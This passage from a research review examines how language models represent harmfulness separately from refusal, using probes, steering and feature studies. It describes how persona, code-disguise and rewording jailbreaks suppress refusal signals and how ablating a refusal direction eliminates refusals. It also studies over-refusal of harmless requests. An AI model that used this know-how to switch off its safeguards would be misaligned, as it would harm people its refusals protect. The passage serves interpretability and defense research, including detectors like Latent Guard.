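The altered prompts also make a better test for Olmo 3. Maruyama and Pace checked whether their directions ranked the original AdvBench and HarmBench requests above the versions with harmless content. Each pair shares a sentence pattern, so the pattern can't be used to tell the two requests apart. The untrained network now scored near chance, and AUROC rose fairly steadily during training. With the rephrased harmless versions, which differ in phrasing from the originals, early scores were high again.

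The matched test shows that ordinary text teaches a model something relevant to harm, but not how much. The matched requests still use different words, such as "bomb" and "bread", so a model could pass by learning which words tend to appear in dangerous contexts, without predicting what the whole request would lead to.

XSTest is a harder test because it uses the same alarming words in harmful and harmless questions. For example, it pairs a question about killing a Python process with "How can I kill a person?" In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, always testing them on a group of questions left out of training. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.878 to 0.931, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.728. The probes outperformed the text-only classifier on all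 eight groups in all four models.

This is the best evidence here that base models represent more than a list of alarming words. The text classifier was trained on only a few hundred examples, too few to learn that a person, unlike a process, can die. A base model has learned this from its training text, and a probe can use it. Recognizing harm depends in large part on such knowledge.

The probes' advantage over the text classifier shrank when Tsatsos applied them to OR-Bench, a set of prompts written by other people. OR-Bench contains toxic requests and harmless ones that sound harmful. The probes' AUROC fell to between 0.669 and 0.840, against 0.640 for the text classifier. They also flagged 29–42% of the harmless requests, so they were still responding partly to how a request sounds.

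Some probes appear to fail in new settings because their cutoff doesn't suit the new data. Suppose a probe has a cutoff of 3.9, and on a new dataset the harmful requests score around 3 and the harmless ones around 1. The probe ranks the requests perfectly, with an AUROC of 1, but labels every harmful request harmless. Tsatsos found a milder case, in which a cutoff that caught 90% of XSTest's harmful questions caught only 19–34% of OR-Bench's toxic ones. Wang and colleagues reported accuracy at a fixed cutoff, whereas Llorente-Saguer's main figure is an AUROC, so their results conflict less than they appear to.

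*When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) used probes to test whether OLMo-2 1B, a smaller relative of Olmo 3, represented moral differences between sentences during its first 36,000 training steps. When the sentences differed by one loaded word, such as "betrayed" in place of "greeted", the probes began to succeed at about step 1,000 and eventually reached 96% accuracy. When the moral difference depended on several words together, they began to succeed at about step 5,000 and leveled off near 77%. The base model first learned which words carry moral weight and later, less completely, how context changes their meaning. The sentences were not requests for help, so the result supports the claim about harmful requests only indirectly.

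### When the direction forms and how alignment training changes it

The harmfulness direction keeps changing during training, mostly in phases. Maruyama and Pace compared the directions from different Olmo 3 checkpoints and found that they fell into three groups: early and middle pretraining (the next-token training that produces the base model), late pretraining, and everything after alignment training began. The largest single shift came between the base model and the end of supervised fine-tuning. The direction barely changed during preference optimization and the remaining training.

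Supervised fine-tuning moved the directions for all seven types of harm together, which suggests that it was rearranging the model's hidden states in general rather than changing its ability to recognize harm. Tsatsos reports a more direct control. Training a base model on a stronger model's written reasoning rotated the harmfulness direction by 31 to 35 degrees, but directions for unrelated properties, such as whether a prompt starts with "How", rotated by similar amounts. The base model's probe still worked afterward, with its AUROC on XSTest changing by no more than 0.011. Ordinary instruction tuning rotated the direction by 17 to 34 degrees and changed the probe's AUROC by between −0.006 and +0.027.

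A probe can survive a rotation because the angle does not determine how well it separates the classes. If the scores of each class follow a bell curve of the same width, and the two averages lie *d* widths apart, then

AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. If the hidden states of the two classes also form equal, round clouds, a direction that is off by an angle θ keeps a share cos θ of the separation *d*. For Gemma-3's 73 degrees that share is 0.29. The aligned model's own direction had an AUROC of 0.979, so the base direction should have managed only about 0.72. It actually scored 0.922, which corresponds to about 70% of the separation. The clouds can't be round, and the hidden states within each class must vary less along the old direction than along the new one.

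Gemma-3's angle also needs some caution. A few of the numbers in a hidden state can be far larger than the rest and dominate any comparison. Tsatsos therefore rescaled every number before measuring angles, and found that one model pair's results varied widely with the choice of prompts if this step was skipped. Llorente-Saguer's method uses unscaled hidden states, so its 73 degrees and Tsatsos's 35 can't be compared directly.

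In Olmo 3, directions from about step 80,000 onward still worked on the aligned model, while those from steps 1,000 and 10,000 did not. Directions from the aligned model also worked on checkpoints back to roughly the same stage. Something close to the final direction therefore existed well before alignment training. However, these scores come from the unmatched prompts, so some of what carried over may be sensitivity to wording. *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) located directions for five kinds of moral concern, including authority and loyalty, in base models. Alignment training strengthened or compressed these directions but did not create them.

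Maruyama and Pace tested whether the early directions can affect behavior by steering the aligned Olmo 3 with directions from six checkpoints and counting refusals on a mix of harmful and harmless questions. Without steering, the model refused about 31% of the questions. The earliest directions tended to make its output incoherent and did not control refusal reliably, even after rescaling. Directions from about step 100,000 onward shifted the refusal rate the expected way, though modestly. Directions from after alignment training had much larger effects at the same strength.

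The late-pretraining directions had a modest effect on refusals, and a direction that merely tracked one dataset's vocabulary would be unlikely to have that effect. This fits the idea that alignment training attaches refusal to something near a distinction the base model already had. It can't show that the base model used the distinction, since all the steering took place in the aligned model. Pushing hidden states toward "harmful" sometimes made the model refuse almost everything, but pushing them toward "harmless" reduced refusals only a little. Perceived harm may be just one of the things that lead a model to refuse, which would fit Zhao and colleagues' finding that harmfulness and refusal have different directions.

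### Why one model has several harmfulness directions

The harmfulness direction that researchers find depends on where in the prompt they look. Llorente-Saguer computed directions in two ways from the same four aligned models. One used the hidden state at the last token of the formatted prompt, where the model is about to begin its reply. The other used the largest value that each number in the hidden state reached anywhere in the prompt, which picks up strong responses to individual words. The two directions were about 73 degrees apart on average, while a randomly chosen direction was about 88 degrees from a harmfulness direction. The 73-degree figure matches Gemma-3's rotation only by coincidence.

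Both directions separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly and largely independently. When Llorente-Saguer removed the last-token direction and fitted a new one, AUROC fell by 0.19 to 0.40 at the last token but changed by no more than 0.02 using the largest values. The model may have one representation of harm that looks different from two positions, or it may have two separate ones. The last-token method is the standard way to find the refusal direction, so in an aligned model it may mix harm with the refusal the model is about to give.

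The layer can matter as well. In Qwen2.5, directions from layers 2 to 20 had AUROCs below 0.80, while one from a later layer had 0.98 or more. The choice of harmless examples matters even more, because the direction captures any consistent difference between them and the harmful ones. If all the harmless examples were recipes, the direction would partly mean "not about cooking."

### One kind of harm or many?

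A request to forge a prescription and a request for a racist joke are harmful for different reasons, so a model might not represent them in the same way. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained separate probes for 55 types of harm on the aligned version of Llama 3.1 8B, then tested how many directions were needed to reproduce all 55 probes. In every layer but one, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the probes' combined squared length, which looks like good evidence for a single concept of harm.

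The result has a simpler possible cause, which is that the probes seem to have shared the same ten harmless Alpaca prompts. The arithmetic is easiest to see with differences of means. The direction for harm type *k* is

vₖ = mₖ − m₀

where mₖ is the mean for that type and m₀ is the harmless mean. Suppose every vₖ consists of a shared part of length 3 and a part of length 1 that is unique to the type and perpendicular to everything else. Any two types then have a cosine similarity of 9/10, where 1 means identical directions. The shared part could be harmfulness, or it could be whatever separates this collection of harmful questions from ten Alpaca prompts.

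Other results from the same study are reasons for caution. The probes averaged 90% accuracy on familiar data but only 65% on new datasets, and 60% when the team used the hidden states that most other studies use. Some of the highest-scoring words for particular harms, such as "say", "top" and "the", are unrelated to those harms. After Shah and colleagues removed a harm type's direction, a newly trained probe was again highly accurate, so a single direction did not contain all the usable information.

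Harm looks less unified in Olmo 3. Violence, non-violent crime, financial crime and drug-related requests stayed close together throughout training, while privacy violations stayed far from them and hate speech lay in between. Supervised fine-tuning moved privacy and hate speech somewhat closer to general harm without merging them. But part of this arrangement already existed in the untrained network, so that part must come from the vocabulary or form of the prompts.

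Moral concepts show a similar mixture of shared and separate structure. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) tracked directions for six kinds of moral concern through the early training of OLMo-2 1B. The directions became related within the first few thousand steps but still spanned about five dimensions, so they did not merge into a single sense of right and wrong. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) found that the weights used to generate different kinds of harmful text overlap considerably. A model could still recognize those harms separately, even if it produces them with the same weights.

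The difference between one concept of harm and several would matter most for privacy. A request to find someone's address may be harmless if the person is a plumber and harmful if the person is an ex-partner in hiding, and it need not contain any alarming words. A base model that recognizes violence from its vocabulary could easily miss this harm. Testing base models on harmful requests of each type alongside harmless counterparts, as XSTest provides for many of its questions, would show whether they recognize such cases too.

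## Inside an aligned model, are recognizing harm and refusing separate?

When an aligned model declines to explain how to make a bomb, it seems to both treat the request as harmful and produce a refusal. A base model can do something like treating the request as harmful without being trained to refuse. In an aligned model the two usually happen together, and the best-known finding about refusal made it easy to think they were the same.

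### One direction that controls refusal

In *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024) studied 13 open chat models from five families, with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model they found a single direction that controlled refusal. Removing it made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding more of it made them refuse harmless requests too. Removing it had little effect on most tests of knowledge and reasoning, so the damage was fairly specific to refusal.

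Many people took this direction to be the model's representation of harm. The team had computed it as a difference of means between harmful and harmless instructions, which is the usual way to compute a harmfulness direction. The refusals it produced also sounded like judgments of danger. When the team added the direction to Gemma 7B and asked for three health benefits of yoga, the model refused, saying yoga "can be dangerous and potentially harmful."

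Arditi and colleagues wrote that the name "refusal direction" describes what the direction does, and that it might represent "harm", "danger" or something with no simple name. Their data couldn't settle which, because chat models refuse nearly all plainly harmful instructions and answer nearly all ordinary ones. A direction found by comparing the two may therefore mix harmfulness with refusal.

### Harmfulness at the end of the instruction, refusal at the end of the prompt

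To separate recognizing harm from refusing, researchers need requests where a model does one without the other. Zhao and colleagues collected harmful instructions that a model accepted and harmless ones that it refused, using chat versions of Llama 2, Llama 3 and Qwen2.

They also compared two places in the prompt, the last token of the instruction and the last token of the whole prompt. These differ because chat software wraps each instruction in a fixed template, which adds a few tokens after the user's last word to show that the model should reply. The model has processed the full request by either point, so it could represent the same things at both. But the team had noticed that models refuse less reliably when the template tokens are missing, which suggests that refusal partly forms at those tokens.

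At each place, the team checked whether the mismatched requests more closely resembled the harmful requests the model had refused or the harmless ones it had accepted.

| Mismatched request | Closer group at the end of the instruction | Closer group at the end of the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | harmful | accepted |
| Harmless but refused | harmless | refused |

At the end of the instruction, hidden states group by whether the request is harmful, but by the end of the prompt they group by whether the model is about to refuse. Zhao and colleagues also tested neighboring tokens. The last token of the instruction was the only one where, in all three models, harmful requests the model accepted grouped with other harmful requests and harmless requests it refused grouped with other harmless ones.

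The difference between the two reference groups gives a harmfulness direction when measured at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction when measured at the end of the prompt. Zhao and colleagues report that in Llama 2 the cosine similarity between the two directions is only about 0.1, or an angle of about 84 degrees.

The team itself raised the objection that the end of the prompt might also encode harmfulness, but incorrectly. If so, a model would accept a harmful request because it had come to represent the request as harmless by the time it replied, and refusal would follow from that latest representation. Grouping alone can't rule this out.

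### The reply inversion test

Adding either the harmfulness direction or the refusal direction to the hidden states of harmless requests makes models refuse. The harmfulness direction might do this by making the request seem harmful, or it might just be another refusal direction.

Zhao and colleagues therefore designed a test in which perceived harm and refusal should lead to opposite answers. They state what the user wants, such as to make a cake, and ask the model to answer "Certainly" if this could cause harm and "No" otherwise. Models often use "Certainly" when they agree to help, while "No" resembles a refusal. A direction that makes the cake seem dangerous should therefore produce "Certainly", while one that only makes the model use the language of refusal should produce "No".

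| Request | Answer without steering | Answer after steering along the harmfulness direction | Answer after adding the refusal direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a cake | No | Certainly (direction added) | No |
| Make a bomb | Certainly | No (direction reversed) | No |

Steering along the harmfulness direction changed the model's answer both ways, as expected if the model uses that direction to judge harm. For the refusal direction, the bomb example is stronger evidence than the cake example. The model would have answered "No" for the cake anyway, so an unchanged answer might mean only that the steering was too weak. For the bomb, adding the refusal direction changed a correct "Certainly" to "No". If the direction represented harm, adding more of it should have kept the answer at "Certainly".

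This is stronger evidence than a probe result because changing the harmfulness direction changes both what the model reports when asked and whether it refuses. Recognition therefore has some influence on refusal in these models, even though the two have different directions.

A reader of Zhao and colleagues' online summary objected to the term "refusal rate" in their chart, because in this test the rate measured how often the model answered "No". Answering "No" to a question about harm isn't refusing, since a model that refused would decline to answer. The reader thought that if the refusal direction mostly produced "No", it had failed to produce a refusal and was perhaps misnamed.

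The team confirmed that they had counted "No" answers and said that the direction's name describes its function. They suggested that the direction makes a model produce words that express refusal in the context, which may be shallower than deciding not to answer. They agreed that it was worth studying whether models represent declining to answer as something more than producing such words. They also expected that if the prompt stopped asking for one of two words, the model would sometimes decline and sometimes still say something like "No".

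The objection weakens the test's evidence about refusal more than its evidence about harmfulness. Turning "No" into "Certainly" is evidence that the harmfulness direction affects judgments of harm, however one classifies "No". But the test doesn't show that the refusal direction has no effect on the model's judgment. The refusal direction changed the answer about the bomb, probably by favoring the word "No" rather than by making bombs seem safe. If so, the answer doesn't reliably show what the model judged.

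### Refusing what the model represents as harmless

A model can refuse a harmless request, which researchers call over-refusal, even when it internally represents the request as harmless. In Zhao and colleagues' data, the model's internal representations of refused harmless requests, measured at the end of the instruction, tended to cluster with those of other harmless requests. These refusals are therefore hard to explain as the model mistaking harmless requests for harmful ones.

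*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) traces refusals of harmless requests to the wording of the training examples. Suppose a developer trains a model to refuse "Write a step-by-step guide to forging a passport." Only the forgery is harmful, but the model may also learn to associate refusal with "Write a step-by-step guide to." The study used GPT-4o to remove the openly harmful words from harmful training examples, leaving ordinary wording like this. In the models' hidden states, the harmless requests they refused were closer to this leftover wording than the harmless requests they accepted were.

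Wang and colleagues' probes similarly misflagged instructions for making bread. That error could come from the probes, but in this case the model itself reacts to the phrasing.

A single refusal direction also doesn't fully explain over-refusal. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) repeated Arditi and colleagues' experiment and found that steering away from the direction cut refusals of harmful requests from 68% to 20%. But the hidden states of wrongly refused requests overlapped with those of requests the model answered, so a line separating refused harmful requests from answered ones would group many over-refusals with the answered requests.

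If models over-refuse mainly because they misjudge harm, developers could reduce over-refusal by teaching them to judge it better. That might not help if innocent phrasing triggers the refusals, because a model could judge harm very well and still refuse harmless requests such as recipes.

### Accepting what the model represents as harmful

*Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (2026) points out that when a disguised request gets past a model, the refusal rate can't show whether the model failed to represent the harm or represented it and didn't act on it. The two failures need different fixes. A model that didn't represent the harm needs more or better safety data, while one that did needs a repair to the mechanism that should act on that representation. The study tried to tell the two apart with a probe, but withdrew the attempt because the probe was not reliable enough.

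Zhao and colleagues found that every type of jailbreak they tested lowered the refusal signal, but with some types the harmfulness signal remained large. In those cases, the models represented the requests as harmful and still helped with them.

*HARC* (Chua, Wu and colleagues, 2026) examines three jailbreaks on Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, each of which had a different effect on the harmfulness and refusal signals at the end of the prompt. One that relied on a persona kept the harmfulness signal and suppressed the refusal signal. One that disguised requests as code suppressed both. One that reworded requests suppressed the harmfulness signal but left the refusal signal active. So a jailbroken model has recognized the harm in some cases and missed it in others. The rewording result also shows that an active refusal signal at the end of the prompt doesn't guarantee a refusal, because the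 model complied anyway.

The team then took the average hidden state over the first 32 tokens of the model's reply. For the persona and rewording jailbreaks, both signals were strong again, much as they are in other harmful replies. For requests disguised as code, they were weaker but still distinguishable from those in harmless replies. A model can thus miss the harm in a request and register it in its own answer, by which point it has already begun to comply. (The team found this later harmfulness direction by comparing harmful replies with harmless ones, so it may reflect what the text contains rather than any judgment that the model should stop.)

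Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness signal to build a detector called Latent Guard. It flags a request if the hidden state at the end of the instruction is closer to the harmful group than to the harmless one. They tested it on successful jailbreaks, ordinary harmful requests that the models had accepted, and harmless requests that the models had refused. On persuasion jailbreaks against Qwen2, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to detect unsafe content. On the other types of jailbreak, it was roughly as good as Llama Guard or better.

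These jailbreaks had all succeeded, so the 75% also roughly measures the gap between recognizing harm and refusing. In about three-quarters of the persuasion cases, Qwen2 helped even though its hidden states for the request fell among those for harmful requests. Persuasion was one of the detector's strongest areas, though, so the figure is weak evidence about jailbreaks in general.

Latent Guard should also keep working when someone trains a model to comply. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions and found that this had little effect on the harmfulness signal. Llorente-Saguer's models, which had lost their refusals through an edit instead of training, still separated harmful from harmless requests.

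If a model often has the information it needs to refuse, strengthening the link between recognizing harm and refusing might work better than teaching it more about harm. Chua and colleagues tried this by training models to activate both the harm and refusal directions on harmful requests, and neither on harmless ones, at the end of the prompt and during the reply. Average jailbreak success fell to less than a quarter of its former rate in both main models, and over-refusal also fell slightly. These results would be expected if the original models had underused their recognition of harm. But the training also rewarded explicit refusals of harmful requests, which could account for some of the improvement.

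### Many ways to refuse

*The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues, 2025) found several directions that control refusal independently of one another, as well as cone-shaped regions of directions that control it. It also showed that editing one direction can change the effect of another even when the two are perpendicular. The low similarity between the harmfulness and refusal directions in Llama 2 is therefore weak evidence by itself that they are separate, and the case for separation has to depend mostly on the reply inversion test.

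Models also refuse for reasons unrelated to harm, such as when a request is missing information, asks for something they can't do, or assumes they have a body. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) found a direction for each of 11 kinds of refusal in three models with about 7 to 9 billion parameters. In Gemma 2 9B, most pairs of directions had a cosine similarity of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few were almost perpendicular. Directions for safety refusals were more similar to one another than to those for incomplete or impossible requests.

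Yet adding any of the 11 directions had much the same effect on how often the models refused. The team chose 200 prompts so that each model normally refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. When they steered Gemma with the direction for incomplete requests, it refused 92% of the harmful prompts and 94% of the harmless ones. The direction for hate speech raised both figures to 100%. The refusals differed in style. The incomplete-request direction produced short expressions of confusion, while safety directions produced talk of harm and illegality.

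The result for incomplete requests may help explain the yoga refusal in Arditi and colleagues' work. A direction can make a model refuse almost everything even if researchers found it using requests that were merely unclear. Steering may push a model toward the style of a safety refusal and lead it to write a reason that fits, whether or not the model represents yoga as dangerous.

Removing directions had less uniform effects than adding them. Most directions found from a single kind of refusal eliminated fewer than a quarter of the refusals in a pooled test when removed, while a direction found from all 11 kinds together eliminated 70–87%. Joad and colleagues' explanation is that nearly all refusals share a core of features, and that other features are specific to a style or subject. Adding any direction activates enough of the core to cause refusal, but removing one leaves some of the features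 that produce refusal in place.

*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) found a similar division between refusals of harmful content and refusals to answer questions about the model itself, such as what instructions its developer gave it. In Gemma 2 9B, the directions for the two kinds of refusal were about 75 degrees apart. Disabling features aligned with one direction mainly reduced that kind of refusal.

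### What refusal draws on

If harmfulness and refusal have different directions but one influences the other, how much of what a model represents about right and wrong affects its refusals? *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared refusing with making moral judgments. In Olmo 3, removing the refusal direction reduced the refusal rate from 25% to zero but changed the model's moral-judgment score by only 0.02. The model stopped refusing but remained about as good at judging whether something was wrong.

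Reblitz-Richardson then swapped parts of Olmo 3's hidden states between 42 matched pairs of requests. Swapping only a harm direction affected both refusals and moral judgments. Swapping more of the model's moral content changed moral judgments further but had no further effect on refusals. About three-quarters of what drove refusal lay outside this moral content. Refusal in Olmo 3 thus seems to depend on a narrow harm signal and on factors outside the moral content, while moral judgment draws on much more of what the model represents.

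A model built this way could recognize a betrayal or an unfair deal when asked about it but still help with it, because those wrongs may barely register on the harm direction. However, this causal evidence comes from one model. The same kind of test on Llama 3.1 8B suggested that its refusals draw on broad moral content, and the result for Qwen 2.5 7B was unclear.

Reblitz-Richardson also compared the direction for deciding to refuse with the direction for giving a disapproving judgment, both measured just before the model replies. Their cosine similarity was 0.10 in Olmo 3, 0.08 in Llama and 0.32 in Qwen. The hidden states at that point vary along only about 8 to 15 effective dimensions, so two unrelated directions would typically have a similarity of around 0.2 or more. The Olmo 3 and Llama figures therefore show no sign of a link between judgment and refusal, but they are not unusual enough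 to show that the models actively separate the two.

The answer also depends on the layer. Chua and colleagues found that in Llama 3.1 8B, the harmfulness and refusal directions were most similar around layer 12 and almost perpendicular in late layers. A researcher who looked only at the middle layers could reasonably conclude that the model had one direction for both.

### How harm detection and refusal work together in Claude

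The clearest account of how recognizing harm and refusing interact comes from Goel, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025). In *Circuits Updates*, they studied what Claude 3.5 Haiku does when someone asks a factual question and says they will use the answer to hurt people. The researchers wrote 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, and the model answered all of them correctly when no one mentioned harm. When a statement of harmful intent came before each question, its accuracy fell to 48.1%.

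The model still picked an option, so it was not refusing in the ordinary sense. But it picked the wrong one about half the time, as it would by guessing. The team wanted to know whether harmful intent had changed what the model represented as true or had interfered with its use of that information.

They used features, which are directions that a separate program finds in the model's hidden states. Each feature tends to respond to one recognizable thing. Even after a statement of harmful intent, a feature that responds to correct answers was more active on the correct option than on the wrong one in 93% of cases. The hidden states still contained information about which option was correct, but the model's answer often didn't reflect it.

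The failure happened in the attention heads, the parts of the network that carry information from earlier tokens to the current one. A head scores each earlier token by how well its features match the current token's, and carries more information from tokens with high scores. Normally, certain heads give the correct option a high score. But Claude also has features that detect harm in a phrase, and a feature the team named "refuse and redirect", which is active when the model detects harm in a request and offers an alternative. When harm detection is active on an option and "refuse and redirect" is active where the model is about to answer, together they lower that option's score.

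The two features have their effect by multiplication. If *h* is the strength of harm detection on an option and *r* the strength of "refuse and redirect", the option's score is roughly

score = b − c · h · r

where b is the score the option would otherwise get and c is a positive constant. To take invented numbers with c = 1, let the correct option have b = 5 and h = 2, and the wrong one b = 2 and h = 0. When r = 0, the correct option wins by 5 to 2. When r = 2, its score falls to 1 and the wrong option wins. Detecting harm has no effect on the choice unless the refusal feature is also active, and the refusal feature has nothing to suppress unless something has registered as harmful.

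The formula predicts that suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature would restore the correct answers, and suppressing it alone brought accuracy back to 93%. The formula also predicts that making the wrong option seem harmful would help, because that option's score would then fall too. When Goel and colleagues strengthened harm detection on the wrong option, accuracy rose to 81%.

Another prediction was that suppressing the harm-detection feature on the correct option would work as well as suppressing refusal, but it did not do so consistently. The team suggests that the model assesses harm with many features across many layers, while refusal depends on a single feature that is easier to switch off. Refusal would then be more fragile than recognition, which fits Zhao and colleagues' finding that recognition survives changes that eliminate refusal. The team presents the work as preliminary,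 and it covers only one model and one unusual way of withholding help.

The base model behind Claude 3.5 Haiku answered all 129 questions correctly even when the user stated a harmful purpose. Goel and colleagues don't know whether alignment training created the "refuse and redirect" mechanism or repurposed one already in the base model.

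## Does alignment training add new concepts or connect existing ones?

It is an open question whether training built Claude 3.5 Haiku's "refuse and redirect" mechanism or repurposed an existing one. The same question arises for any model that learns to refuse, and there are three main hypotheses.

Alignment training may create a new concept, allowing the model to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones when the base model could not. If the base model already represents this difference but the representation doesn't affect whether it declines, training may connect the two. If harmful requests already make the base model somewhat more likely to decline, training may strengthen that existing connection.

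A simple formula helps keep these apart. Let *s* be how strongly a request registers as harmful in the hidden states, *w* how far each unit of *s* pushes the model toward refusing, and *t* the push that a refusal requires. The model refuses when

w · s > t

If training creates a new concept, *s* carries no information about harm in the base model. If it makes a new connection, *s* is already informative but *w* starts at zero. If it strengthens a connection, *w* starts above zero and training raises it. (Training could also lower *t*, which would look much the same from outside.) The hypotheses predict different results when researchers compare a base model with its aligned version:

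| Test | New concept | New connection | Stronger connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Train a probe for harm on the base model, controlling for wording | Near chance | Works | Works |
| Steer the base model toward "harmful" | No such direction to add | No extra refusals | Extra refusals |
| Add the aligned model's refusal direction to the base model | Little effect | Little effect, if refusing is itself new | Extra refusals |
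| Look for features that only the aligned model has | A feature for harm | A feature for refusing | Only stronger versions of old features |

Probes detect harmfulness about as easily in base models as in aligned ones, which is evidence against the simplest version of the view that alignment training adds a new concept. Zhou, Yu and colleagues interpreted their own probe results as evidence that training connects existing concepts.

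### The superficial alignment hypothesis

The view that alignment training only connects existing concepts goes back to *LIMA* (2023), in which Chunting Zhou and colleagues turned a base model into a strong instruction follower with just 1,000 training examples. They proposed the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities during pretraining, and that alignment training teaches it which format to use with people. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) lists several findings that support the hypothesis, including that fine-tuning mostly changes the probabilities of stylistic tokens.

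Critics replied that if the abilities were already there, a little training should bring a model to its best performance, and on many tasks it takes a lot. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, blame the dispute partly on undefined words such as "knowledge". They propose to measure how much information someone has to add to a model to make it good at a task:

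C(T, δ | θ) = length of the shortest program that scores at least δ on task T, given the weights θ

The program includes whatever it uses to adapt the model, such as training examples, extra weights or a prompt. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is that many tasks need a long program without access to a model but only a short one with it. Nobody can compute the length of the shortest possible program, but any program that works gives an upper limit on it.

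The team tested three open models on math problems, translation and following instructions. Programs of 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance on some of these tasks. But a base model typically needed megabytes or gigabytes to reach its best performance, far more than a model that had already been through the later training. The critics therefore have a point.

None of these tasks involved refusing, and even for harm, program length could not show whether training added a new concept or connected existing ones. In a model with 4,096 numbers per hidden state, one direction takes about 8 kilobytes at 16 bits per number, so 151 kilobytes has room for 18 new directions. A short program can't hold everything a model needs to know about poisons, fraud and hot tubs to judge requests about them. Short programs are therefore evidence that this knowledge comes from pretraining, but alignment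 training could still add a new way of summarizing it.

*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) tests this more directly by comparing what probes can decode from six base models and their aligned versions with what the models answer. It used judgments unrelated to harm, such as whether a person or an AI had written a German text. Probes separated the two kinds of text well, but the models' answers separated them poorly and often ranked them in the wrong order. Alignment training made the answers worse, lowering their sensitivity (the distance between the two classes in units of their spread) by 0.34 on average.

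The other task was to judge whether statements, including negated ones, were true. Probes decoded truth almost perfectly in every model, but several base models failed to use this information in their answers, which alignment training corrected. In both tasks, the models already had the information before alignment training, and the training changed how they used it to answer.

Laubrock also swapped hidden states between versions of the same model to find where the change was. From the middle layers onward, swapping the states at the tokens after the text transferred the change from one version to the other, while swapping the states of the text itself did not. We would expect this if training added a new connection, because the model's representation of the text would stay the same and only later steps would differ. The result was less clear in earlier layers, where the states of the true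 and false statements themselves also contributed in all four models Laubrock traced, and strongly in one.

Training can also connect the answer to the wrong internal direction. Laubrock added 2,000 correctly labeled judgments of news texts to a model's fine-tuning data. The model got better at telling human from AI writing in newspapers and textbooks, but it ranked chat messages backward. Its answers on chats followed a direction that a probe trained on news had found in the base model. Training had attached the answer to this existing direction, which tracked authorship in news but misled the model on chats. Safety training can go wrong in the same way, as with the models that learned to refuse in response to innocent phrasing.

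### Base models already refuse some harmful requests

Language models can refuse harmful instructions before alignment training, although researchers assumed for a while that models learn to refuse only in that training. Connor Kissane and three colleagues tested this assumption in 2024 on the base models Qwen 1.5 0.5B, Gemma 2 9B and LLaMA 1 7B. They gave each model 100 harmful instructions, formatted as a conversation between a user and an assistant, and counted replies that began with a common refusal phrase such as "I cannot". The base models refused 48% of the instructions on average, and the chat models made from them refused 90%.

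The team then computed a refusal direction from each chat model and its base model, and tested both directions in the base model. Adding either direction made the base models refuse more than 88% of the harmful instructions and also made them refuse harmless ones. Removing the direction from the Qwen and Gemma base models eliminated nearly all their refusals.

The removal result is more informative than the addition result, because Joad and colleagues later found that many different directions cause refusal when added. But if removing a direction stops a base model from refusing, the base model was using that direction. Alignment training therefore seems to have strengthened a mechanism that already worked in Qwen and Gemma.

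The team recognized an obvious confound, which is that Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 learned from text collected after ChatGPT's release, when the web contained many chatbot refusals. Some developers also prepare pretraining data in ways that resemble alignment training. Google filtered unsafe text out of Gemma 2's data. Qwen2's developers used earlier Qwen models to write some of its pretraining data and added instruction-following examples, and readers of Kissane's results suspected that Qwen 1.5 had similar data. If so, these models may have learned to refuse from examples much like those in alignment training.

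LLaMA 1 is the control, because its pretraining data predates ChatGPT. It still refused about half of the harmful instructions, so chatbot text is not the only source of refusals. Its refusals were short and blunt, while those of Vicuna, its chat version, were long and moralizing. Steering LLaMA 1 with its own refusal direction often produced "incompetent refusals", in which the model says it doesn't understand or doesn't know how. Removing that direction did not stop LLaMA 1 from refusing. The direction also failed to remove refusals from Vicuna, although Vicuna's own direction worked.

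The team concluded that alignment training may have changed the mechanism more in the LLaMA 1 family than in the newer ones. Another possible explanation is that LLaMA 1 is a weaker model, which sometimes repeated the instruction.

Whether a base model refuses also depends a lot on how the prompt describes the speaker. Pythia 12B, another base model from before ChatGPT, refused only 13% of harmful requests under the plain labels "User" and "Assistant". When the prompt began with Vicuna's description of a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, though often incompetently. Polite assistants in a base model's training text often decline to help with crimes, presumably more often than characters such as a villain's henchman do.

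In the formula, *w* varies with the character a base model is writing, so alignment training may work partly by making one scrupulous character the default. This would count as strengthening a connection, but the model might lose that connection when a prompt gives it another character to play.

### Comparing truth with refusal

If alignment training changes a model's responses but not its concepts, directions for concepts should carry over from base to aligned models better than directions for responses. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared a direction for whether a statement is true with a direction for refusal, mainly in the Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B families.

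The truth direction transferred almost perfectly from the Llama base model to the aligned model. A probe trained on the base model classified true and false statements in the aligned model about as well as a probe trained on the aligned model itself. Across six sets of statements, its accuracy was between 2.3 points lower and 3.8 points higher. Steering with the base model's direction changed the aligned model's answers about as effectively as steering with the aligned model's own direction.

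To measure refusal, the team gave 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests to the base model, Meta's aligned model, and a third model that the Tulu project made from the same base model by supervised fine-tuning alone. The table shows the share of requests each model refused.

| Model and edit | No edit | Using its own direction | Using the base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, removing (harmful requests) | 21% | 17% | – |
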